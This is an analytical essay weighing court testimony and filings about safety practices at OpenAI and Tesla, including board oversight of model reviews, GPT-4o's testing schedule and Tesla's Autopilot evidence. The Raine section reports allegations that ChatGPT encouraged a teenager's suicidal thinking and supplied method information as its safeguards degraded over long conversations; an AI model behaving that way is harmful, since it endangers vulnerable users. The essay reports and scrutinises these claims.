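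McCauley explained why an uninformed board was a problem for safety. According to Piedmont Exedra, she joined in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure because a nonprofit board could resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She also testified that she increasingly doubted whether the board had meaningful control over OpenAI's for-profit arm, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

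OpenAI's lawyers tried to show that the directors did not know the company well. In his deposition, Sutskever said he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met, and he believed Toner lived in Washington, D.C., at least part of the time. The testimony may have weakened the two directors as witnesses, but it also supports McCauley's point, because directors who come in for meetings cannot inspect a model themselves and depend heavily on what the chief executive tells them.

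Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, so a juror might reasonably have discounted her account. The board's emails and minutes should show whether anyone told the directors about the release beforehand.

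The best-known accusation of a skipped safety review concerns GPT-4 in India. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a press summary of the events around Altman's firing, states that Microsoft tested GPT-4 there without approval from a safety committee it shared with OpenAI, and that Altman did not tell the board. The committee was probably the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), OpenAI's internal body that reviewed models for risk before release. Microsoft apparently ran the test through its search engine, Bing. If so, ordinary users had access to the model before the reviewers approved it.

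According to the same summary, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

The summary is not testimony, and it describes different conduct by Altman in each episode. In India, Microsoft ran the test and Altman allegedly kept quiet about it, which would reflect badly on him only if he knew at the time. With the three enhancements, he allegedly told the directors something false. The India test may still be more worrying for safety, because it suggests that OpenAI's largest partner could give users access to a model without waiting for the review. The committee's dated approvals should settle most of the facts in both episodes.

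### Reasons to doubt the directors, and Altman's reply

Some of Sutskever's deposition helped OpenAI. He called the process that led to Altman's firing "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He also said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam." Much of the board's evidence against Altman therefore came from someone who had long wanted him removed, though the directors may well have had good reasons to distrust him.

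Eddy also asked about Toner's attitude to Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI leaders. Sutskever recalled that Toner had published an article in October 2023 that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he had supported asking her to leave the board. He testified that on the weekend after the firing, the directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the merger, and Toner seemed to him the most supportive of it.

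Sutskever also recalled a meeting that weekend or soon after at which OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. OpenAI's lawyers presumably wanted jurors to find her reply reckless. A charity's director might in principle be right to let a company fail rather than let it do harm. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he thought that November 2023 was definitely not one of them.

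Altman testified in person on May 12. Under what Ortutay and O'Brien call a barrage of questions from Musk's lawyer, he said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He also argued, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), that OpenAI could not have raised the money it needed without becoming a for-profit company. He may be right, but this does not address the directors' complaint, because a company raising billions of dollars can still tell its board which models have passed review.

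### The safety teams that OpenAI closed

Rosie Campbell, who testified for Musk on May 7, worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. The team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things better than people) and how to reduce them. Piedmont Exedra reports that it worried particularly about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability. OpenAI also had a Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI in line with human values and under human control.

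OpenAI closed both teams in 2024. Campbell said that members could look for other jobs at the company, but she did not see one that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left. She testified that without such work it would be "difficult to achieve the mission." During her years there, she had seen OpenAI shift its focus from research toward products.

Campbell's testimony is good evidence about the team closures and why she left. It is weaker evidence about how much safety work OpenAI stopped doing, because a company can close a team and move its people and projects elsewhere. To judge that, it would help to know how many people and how much computing power OpenAI assigned to safety before and after the closures, and what happened to each team's projects.

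On cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous amounts of computing power, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. OpenAI had used this need to justify commercializing. Campbell agreed that commercial AI products needed that much computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." OpenAI might need far less computing power and money if it could fulfill the mission through research, but it needs both if it has to build the most advanced systems itself to make them safe.

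Campbell was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones who left. Eddy had asked Sutskever at his deposition whether he viewed Toner and McCauley as experts in AI safety. His lawyer objected, the lawyers argued about relevance, and Eddy moved on before Sutskever answered.

### Following the GPT-4 Turbo claim through the record

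The most specific safety accusation at trial was that Altman wrongly told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had excused a model from DSB review. The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. The accusation appears in a memo, two depositions and a question to an expert witness, but its substance varies.

#### Sutskever's memo

In 2023 Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. One or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified that he thought the board should fire Altman.

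Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear." The memo survived and became Exhibit 19 in Musk v. Altman. Sutskever used a disappearing message to report a problem, whereas in Waymo v. Uber the executives of the accused company used them.

One section of the memo is titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB." Jason is Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. Every screenshot in that section came from Murati.

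#### What Sutskever knew

Eddy asked Sutskever what he knew about this firsthand. He said he had not spoken to Kwon about it and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. When she asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He had thought he knew at the time, based only on what others had told him.

He also repeated Murati's account of how Altman had left an earlier job, and he did not check it with the colleague she had heard it from. When Eddy asked why he had not talked to the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had "fully believed" Murati. The memo suggested that the directors talk to certain employees, but he did not know whether they ever did.

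Sutskever did not withdraw the accusation, though. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, Sutskever said no. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." At trial on May 11, he confirmed that he had written the memo.

His answers mean that the memo cannot corroborate Murati's testimony, so she is the only witness on this point. The screenshots could provide further evidence if they contain Altman's or Kwon's own words, since those would be records from the time rather than anyone's memory.

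The transcript also warrants some caution. The version posted online has only 27 of at least 353 pages, so Sutskever may have qualified these answers elsewhere. Eddy complained at the end that Musk's lawyers had handed over exhibits with passages already highlighted. Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, agreed that the highlighting was not in the originals.

Sutskever also had reasons to favor each side. He had founded a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024, but he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left. His lawyer told him not to say how much the interest was worth. He also thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His financial interest gave him a reason not to damage OpenAI, which makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible and his concessions to OpenAI's lawyer somewhat less so.

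#### What Murati said

Jurors saw Murati's recorded deposition on May 6. In it, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department did not think the model needed to go through the DSB. Murati answered "No" when a lawyer then asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling her the truth, The Verge reported.

She testified that she checked with Kwon and confirmed that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing," a difference she called a "misalignment." AI Directory, a site that summarizes AI news, adds that she made sure the model went through the DSB anyway.

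Murati knows firsthand what Altman and Kwon each told her, but not necessarily what Kwon told Altman. Altman may have lied, but he may also have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon may have given her and Altman different answers at different times. The lawyer's question began with "As you understand it," so her "No" is sworn evidence of what she believed about Altman's honesty. Her testimony is much stronger evidence that the two men's accounts differed than that Altman knew his was false.

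Press accounts do not treat this difference consistently. Futurism's *Under Oath* carefully says that Altman "incorrectly told her" that the lawyers had cleared the model, while AI Directory says he lied. Bloomberg Government made a different kind of mistake, reporting that Murati accused Musk of "creating chaos" among executives. Khaleej Times reports that she accused Altman, which fits the rest of her testimony about working under him.

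Murati has since co-founded an AI company that competes with OpenAI. But in 2023 she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a better explanation of why they had fired him. She said OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart." She also described her criticism of him as "completely management related." This makes it less likely that she invented the story to hurt him, and suggests that she saw the incident mainly as an example of how hard he made her job rather than as evidence that OpenAI was releasing dangerous models.

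#### Whether it was the same model

The reports of Murati's testimony describe the model only as new or as one of OpenAI's GPT models. An unsigned repost, diyhaven858's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, citing The New Yorker, but the repost would be weak evidence on its own.

Sutskever's deposition is much better evidence that the model was GPT-4 Turbo. Eddy directed him to the section of his memo about Altman lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion, called it "the Turbo matter," and asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. Murati, who had supplied the screenshots, testified about the same three people, review board and disputed statement, so she was very likely describing the same model.

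#### What Musk's lawyer told the expert

On May 7, the day after jurors watched Murati's testimony, Molo questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's hired expert on how nonprofits should operate. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo asked him to assume, among other things, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

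Sutskever did not know whether the review took place, and Murati reportedly made sure that it did, so neither supports the first half of that assumption. Molo may have had other evidence, or may have meant that OpenAI released the model before the review was complete. But the accusation had changed from making a false statement to a colleague to releasing an unreviewed model, which is far more serious.

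Molo's question was proper because lawyers may ask experts to assume facts that they hope to prove. Schizer's job was to say what those facts would mean if they were true. Schizer estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 on the case so far, at $1,500 an hour. Regardless of his pay, his opinion could not make the assumption more likely to be true. Someone who read only a summary of his testimony could easily think that a former law school dean had found that OpenAI skipped a safety review.

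#### What the evidence establishes

Ortutay and O'Brien report that Altman disagreed with the witnesses who called him dishonest, but their account includes no specific answer from him about the DSB. Kwon's side of the story appears in these reports only as Murati described it. That leaves the parts of the claim with very different support:

| Part of the claim | What it rests on | How far it can be trusted |
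|---|---|---|
| The model was GPT-4 Turbo | Sutskever's memo and deposition, which match Murati's account | Very likely |
| Altman told Murati that the lawyers did not think it needed DSB review | Murati's sworn account of her own conversation | Probably true |
| Kwon told Murati something different | Murati's sworn account of her own conversation | Probably true; Kwon could confirm or deny it |
| Altman knew that what he said was false | Murati's belief, which Sutskever repeated | Possible but unproven |
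| OpenAI released the model without DSB review | An assumption that Musk's lawyer gave an expert | Unsupported, and at odds with reports of Murati's testimony |

No judge or jury decided any of these points. The DSB's records could settle the last one by showing whether the board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo before its release.

If Murati's account is right, OpenAI's review process worked in this case because a senior executive doubted what the chief executive told her and checked it with someone else. A more junior employee might not have felt able to do that, so the episode offers little reassurance about the process. A chief executive can apparently waive a review by citing the lawyers, which means the process depends heavily on someone being willing to check with them.

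### Limits on evidence about AI risk

Jurors heard far more about whether people at OpenAI followed safety procedures than about how dangerous AI might be. Molo asked what Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher testifying for Musk, could discuss. Judge Gonzalez Rogers replied that existential risk, the possibility of AI wiping out humanity, was outside the scope of the trial. She also cut Musk off when he testified about an AI doomsday.

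This made legal sense because the claims concerned promises about a charity and who had profited from it, and jurors could decide whether OpenAI had broken those promises without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. A long argument about that danger could also have frightened them into punishing OpenAI for something it had not promised to avoid. The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell from the testimony whether the DSB's reviews were good enough for the risks involved, even where it shows that a review took place.

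Gonzalez Rogers also limited what jurors could learn about official oversight of OpenAI. In a pretrial order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) allowed the company's witnesses to say that its restructuring involved negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but not to describe the details of those negotiations or what the attorneys general decided. The order mostly granted a request from Musk, who presumably did not want jurors to defer to officials who had examined the restructuring under different legal standards.

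Musk tried unsuccessfully to keep the safety record of his own company, xAI, out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he had presented himself in court as a leading advocate for AI safety, while OpenAI argued that he had been comfortable with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he expected to control it.

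During cross-examination, a lawyer also asked Musk whether xAI had built Grok by distilling OpenAI's models, which means training a model on their output. Musk first said that this was common practice among AI companies. Asked whether that meant yes, he said, "Partly." His admission is better evidence than most of what rivals say about each other's training methods, because he made it under oath and against his own company's interest. The case included no claim against xAI over distillation, and the public learned of the practice at xAI only because Musk had sued OpenAI.

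### Why the verdict did not settle the safety claims

Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) observed that nobody had produced a "smoking-gun" document. Gonzalez Rogers said that the case, like many others, came down to "who the jurors are going to believe." The jurors ultimately did not have to say which safety witnesses they believed.

On May 18, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI based its defense on three cutoff dates, according to The American Bazaar: August 5, 2021, for the first count; August 5, 2022, for the second; and November 14, 2021, for the third. A count was too late if the harm behind it had happened before its cutoff. Musk filed the federal suit on August 5, 2024, so the limit was apparently three years for the first count and two for the second. The jury found that he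 knew about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

The safety episodes came later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Altman allegedly misinformed the board about the GPT-4 enhancements that winter, and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo took place in 2023. All three were recent enough to sue over when Musk filed, but he used them as evidence for a different claim, that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Jurors decided that he had waited too long to bring that claim.

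The verdict therefore neither weakens nor supports the testimony of Murati, Toner and McCauley. Even a win for Musk on the merits might not have settled the safety claims, because a jury could have relied only on OpenAI's deals with Microsoft to find that it broke its promises, without deciding what Altman told anyone about the DSB.

Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, and DW reports that his lawyer reserved the right to do so. An appeal would be somewhat unusual because the jury was only advisory. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, though they can make the outcome look more legitimate. The appeals judges would therefore review Gonzalez Rogers's decision, presumably focusing mainly on the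 deadline. If Musk won on that issue, he would still have to prove his case, and Altman and Kwon could then face specific questions about GPT-4 Turbo.

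## What crash and injury suits disclose about testing

In Musk v. Altman, lawyers asked about safety reviews mainly to find out whether Altman had been honest about them. A suit over a crash or a death is about the safety of the product itself, so the plaintiff's lawyers can demand test results, incident reports and records of internal arguments about whether the product was ready for release.

The legal claims give both sides reasons to bring out that evidence. A typical suit alleges that the product's design was defective, that the company failed to warn people about its dangers, and that the company was careless. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 California Supreme Court decision, a manufacturer may have to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks once the plaintiff shows that the design caused an injury. A company would struggle to prove this without explaining how it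 tested the product. A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew or could have known, so the plaintiff looks for warnings from the company's own staff. Plaintiffs who want punitive damages look even harder, because they have to show something worse than ordinary carelessness.

These suits vary a lot in how much they make public. Two suits against Tesla have produced revealing testimony and a large verdict, while the best-known suit against OpenAI has so far added little to what journalists had already reported.

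### How Tesla made its 2016 self-driving video

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, died in March 2018 when his Tesla crashed in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot engaged. His family sued Tesla, alleging its technology was fundamentally unsafe. According to Fortune (2023), federal investigators said the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel at impact and he might have been playing a game on his phone, so the case was partly about why a driver would trust Autopilot so much.

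In mid-2022 the family's lawyers deposed Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software. They asked about a video Tesla had released in October 2016, when Elluswamy was an engineer on the Autopilot team. Tesla stated in a caption that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that "The car is driving itself." Musk promoted the video on Twitter with a similar claim.

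Elluswamy testified that the car was following a route Tesla had mapped in advance. Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023) adds that the video showed the car stopping at a red light and accelerating at a green one, which the system could not do at the time. Drivers had to take control during test runs, and when Tesla tried to show the car parking itself, a test car apparently hit a fence in the company's parking lot, according to Collision Repair.

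Press accounts differ on when human drivers took control. Boing Boing (2023) describes a car on a predetermined route "with human drivers intervening to take control," which suggests that people drove during part of the published video. Reuters, which broke the story, reported that the interventions happened during test runs. In that version, Tesla kept trying until it had a run it could use. Not telling viewers about the failed runs would be misleading, but it is not the same as presenting a human's driving as the software's.

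The testimony that reporters quoted about Tesla's self-driving video is milder than the headline word "staged." According to Newser's *Engineer Says Tesla Self-Driving Video Was Staged* (2023), the engineer, Elluswamy, said the intent was "not to accurately portray what was available for customers in 2016" but to show what Tesla could build. That is still a serious admission, since the video's caption contained no such qualification.

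The deposition is strong evidence of how Tesla made the video because Elluswamy worked on the team, was under oath, and gave answers that hurt his own employer. Unnamed Tesla employees had already told The New York Times about the route in 2021, according to Gizmodo's *Tesla Employee Testifies Autopilot Video Was Actually Staged*. The lawsuit backed their claim with sworn testimony from a senior engineer, although the public transcript is partly redacted, according to Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*.

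It is much weaker evidence about how Tesla tested the software it sold. Engineers run tests to find failures, so a few interventions and a damaged fence are unremarkable by themselves. The car in the video was also not running the system customers had. The family's lawyers presumably wanted jurors to conclude that such publicity led drivers like Huang to pay less attention. That is plausible, but it is unclear from reports of the deposition whether Huang ever saw the video. Tesla settled for an undisclosed amount in April 2024, just before the trial was due to start, so jurors never considered the question.

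### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

Benavides v. Tesla reached a jury. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

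Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs agreed that he had been careless but argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said after the verdict that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but chose not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. In closing arguments, he said the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot*.

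The dispute most relevant to Tesla's internal practices was over data and video that the car recorded in the seconds before the crash. The Associated Press reported that Tesla repeatedly denied having this material. A forensic data expert hired by the plaintiffs then recovered it, and the plaintiffs showed that Tesla had had it all along. Tesla said that it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there.

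Tesla's explanation could be true, since large companies do lose track of files and the lawyers who answer discovery requests depend on what engineers tell them. But it would still raise a safety concern. Recordings of real crashes show a developer how its system behaves in situations that its tests may have missed. If Tesla did not know it had the recording of a fatal Autopilot crash, its engineers had probably not studied it closely. If they had studied it, the denials are much harder to excuse. Neither possibility is a finding, and whether a company should be punished for failing to produce evidence is a separate question under the law of spoliation.

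Disclosure can also depend heavily on a plaintiff's resources. Without an expert who could recover the data, these plaintiffs might have had to accept Tesla's answer, and the jury would have decided the case with less evidence.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash and the driver, McGee, responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $19.5 million in compensatory damages for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensatory figures are Tesla's one-third share of total compensatory damages of about $129 million. Punitive damages make up more than four fifths of what Tesla owes, even though the jury put most of the blame on McGee.

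Later that month, Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). It objected, among other things, that the jury had heard Musk's public claims about Autopilot, according to Electrek (2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused in a decision made public on February 20, 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal (2026) reports.

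Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On July 9, 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups filed a brief urging the court to vacate the verdict. The groups object to what they call a new duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features" and argue that the punitive damages are excessive. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed their own brief the same day. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to rule for Tesla, order a new trial, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would be about $128 million if only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages counts. The appeal was still pending that summer.

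If Tesla wins, the finding that it was partly responsible may be overturned, but the evidence about the recovered data will still be public. Electrek reports that Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement, which might have kept that evidence from coming out at trial.

### The week of tests before GPT-4o's release

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thinking and gave him information about methods. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the central question was whether OpenAI had rushed out an unsafe version of the chatbot to beat its competitors.

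That version was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on May 13, 2024. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Altman moved up the launch after learning that Google would present a new model on May 14. It says OpenAI compressed "months of planned safety evaluation into just one week, according to reports." It also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

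The main report behind the one-week claim is a Washington Post article from July 2024, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush. One of the three complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." Edelson's firm quotes the same remark.

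A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed to the Post that the evaluations took place during a single week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the schedule was "squeezed" and "just not the best way to do it." The team had done practice runs in the preceding weeks, booked human evaluators in several cities, and agreed with Murati and other leaders to release an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the company had cut corners.

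There is therefore strong evidence that the testing lasted a week, though nobody has confirmed it under oath. But the tests were designed to look for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, not to find out how ChatGPT would respond to a suicidal teenager over several months. OpenAI could have run them for a year without learning anything useful about the danger that Adam's parents are suing over.

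The complaint also goes further than the article. The Post reported that OpenAI's leaders set the launch date and that employees complained, but it did not report that Altman personally overruled anyone or that months of testing had been planned. The lawyers may have other sources for these claims, but they do not name any in that passage.

They also quote William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, describing a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, and place the remark after the launch. Saunders had resigned in February 2024, according to the Post, so he almost certainly did not see the tests that spring. His remark is relevant to OpenAI's safety culture in general but poor evidence about GPT-4o.

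### What OpenAI's documents show about the tests

OpenAI described its testing in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a public safety report issued three months after the launch. More than 100 outside red teamers worked with versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, covering self-harm among other subjects. OpenAI also wrote that it evaluated the model for catastrophic risks throughout development, with a final sweep before launch. The week that the Post described may have been that final sweep.

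This contradicts any suggestion that OpenAI did only one week of safety testing, but it does not show that the company tested the relevant danger well. The system card is mostly about speech, which was new, and some of the red teaming took place after the text version was public. For text and images, OpenAI wrote that it had found no risks beyond those it had described for earlier models. Adam used GPT-4o after that conclusion, and OpenAI's lawyers will probably have to explain what it was based on.

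The family has a better argument about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o than about how quickly it did so. The argument draws on OpenAI's August 2025 safety report for GPT-5, a later model. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a test of self-harm instructions that used one question at a time, but 73.5 percent on a newer test that used conversations of several turns. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o "almost entirely" with single prompts, even though the company expected people to have long conversations with the model.

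The difference between the two scores is striking, but the conversations in the newer test may have been harder in other ways. The lawyers' conclusion is also too broad, because red teamers held multi-turn conversations with GPT-4o in three of the four phases of their work, according to the system card. Their work was exploratory, though, and a company can explore long conversations without measuring how often its safeguards fail in them. OpenAI's internal results would show whether it had measured this before the launch.

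On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged a weakness of this kind, writing in a blog post that in long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." The family's lawyers treat this in the complaint as proof that OpenAI had been hiding the flaw. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time," which could mean before the release or a year after it, and the lawyers allow for both possibilities. How blameworthy OpenAI was depends heavily on the date, which only internal records are likely to settle.

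The complaint also describes OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT more broadly than the quoted documents support. The lawyers say that until May 2024 OpenAI required ChatGPT to flatly refuse "any discussion of suicide," but the guidelines they reproduce required it to refuse only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The new rules did tell the model not to end such conversations, but also to encourage people to seek help. The lawyers say OpenAI made the change to keep users engaged, and they blame the rushed launch for contradictions in the rules. Both claims are guesses that discovery could confirm or refute.

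### OpenAI's answer and the slow start of discovery

In its November 2025 response, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Claims Journal (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

These points concern causation, not the claims about testing, which OpenAI may not have had to answer yet. Particle News' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, a machine-written summary, describes the filing as a general denial. In some cases, California lets a defendant deny the whole complaint at once instead of responding to each paragraph, as OpenAI did when xAI sued it in federal court. If the summary is right, the answer contains no useful admissions about the schedule.

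OpenAI gave the court the chat transcripts under seal. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the complaint quoted them selectively and that the company wanted to protect sensitive material. The family later chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. The transcripts would be valuable evidence of how the model behaved with one user, but they cannot show what OpenAI's testers had seen before the launch.

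On February 3, 2026, a judge combined the family's case with 11 other suits against OpenAI. The order, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused all 12 suits and barred new discovery motions until another judge took over. OpenAI had supported combining the cases, and the Raines had opposed it. The plaintiffs who requested the combination predicted "terabytes" of electronic data and depositions of many company witnesses. Having one judge manage discovery for all 12 suits could eventually produce a fuller record than separate disputes over the same documents, but combining them has slowed the first case.

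In August, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still deciding which lawyers would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). As of late 2026, none of the cases appears to have gone to trial, and OpenAI's internal test records for GPT-4o do not seem to have become public.

The one-week claim has spread to other complaints. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, alleges that Altman "compressed months of safety testing into a single week," without mentioning reports in that sentence. It also quotes Sutskever's and Murati's criticisms of Altman, which became famous during the Musk trial. Those criticisms and the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed DSB review date from 2023, so they are not evidence about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced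 three more suits against OpenAI in October. The lawyers in these complaints mostly seem to be relying on the same article, so the repeated allegation is not necessarily backed by new evidence.

The three cases give very different support to what people say about testing:

| Case | Documented or confirmed | Inferred | Only alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang v. Tesla | Tesla filmed its video on a pre-mapped route, and earlier attempts had failed (sworn testimony) | The video made drivers trust Autopilot too much | Autopilot was fundamentally unsafe |
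| Benavides v. Tesla | Tesla had crash data that it had denied having (expert recovery, and Tesla's admission of a mistake) | Tesla's engineers had not studied the recording closely | Tesla hid the data on purpose |
| Raine v. OpenAI | OpenAI ran catastrophic-risk tests on GPT-4o in one week (press interviews, including with OpenAI's side) | OpenAI measured GPT-4o's self-harm safeguards mainly with single prompts | Altman overruled staff who asked for more time, and the rush weakened protections for suicidal users |

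### Why injury suits reveal more, but only after harm

Crash and injury suits have left an uneven record, but it contains more about testing than the trade secret cases do. Waymo's lawyers had little reason to pursue Levandowski's message about a "close call" in a truck test. If that truck had hit someone, the injured person's lawyer would have asked for the vehicle's logs, the test plan and the name of everyone who heard about it. Two rival developers may also both prefer to keep engineering details out of the public file, while injury plaintiffs have no technology of their own to protect.

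But nobody can bring an injury suit over a near miss. If a Figure robot punched a refrigerator and missed the employee next to it, as Gruendel alleges, the employee has no injury to sue over. The allegation became public only because Figure fired Gruendel. A company can test badly for years without facing an injury suit if it is lucky, or if victims cannot trace the harm to its product.

The evidence also arrives late. In January 2023, more than six years after Tesla released its 2016 video, the public learned how the company had made it. The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had greatly improved its technology by then. A court may not decide whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o properly until the company has replaced the model several times. Such a ruling could still compensate a family and make other developers more careful, but it would come too late to protect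 the people who used the model.

This delay is most serious for the tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week, which were meant to detect whether a model could help someone carry out an attack that kills large numbers of people. An injury suit directly about a failure in those tests could begin only after such an attack. The Raine plaintiffs may obtain some of the test records anyway, because they have made the launch schedule part of their case, but OpenAI can reasonably object that tests for biological weapons have little to do with how its chatbot responded to their son.

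## How records are kept out of court or out of public view

The Raine family's lawyers may eventually obtain OpenAI's test records for GPT-4o, but that would not make the records public. Evidence about a company's safety practices can be lost or withheld long before anyone files it in open court. People who know about a problem may have promised not to discuss it, and the company may have deleted the messages that describe it. Courts keep much of the remaining evidence under seal.

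### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to give up their right to criticize it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox reporter, Kelsey Piper, who had seen the exit agreement. The agreement lasted for life, and even admitting that it existed was a violation. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

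Most technology companies require staff to protect confidential information. A non-disparagement term goes further by covering accurate criticism that reveals no secrets. The ban on mentioning the agreement also meant that outsiders could not tell whether a former safety researcher was silent because of a contract or because there was nothing to criticize.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He admitted that its exit documents had included a provision about canceling equity and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. His signature weakens his denial but does not prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely.

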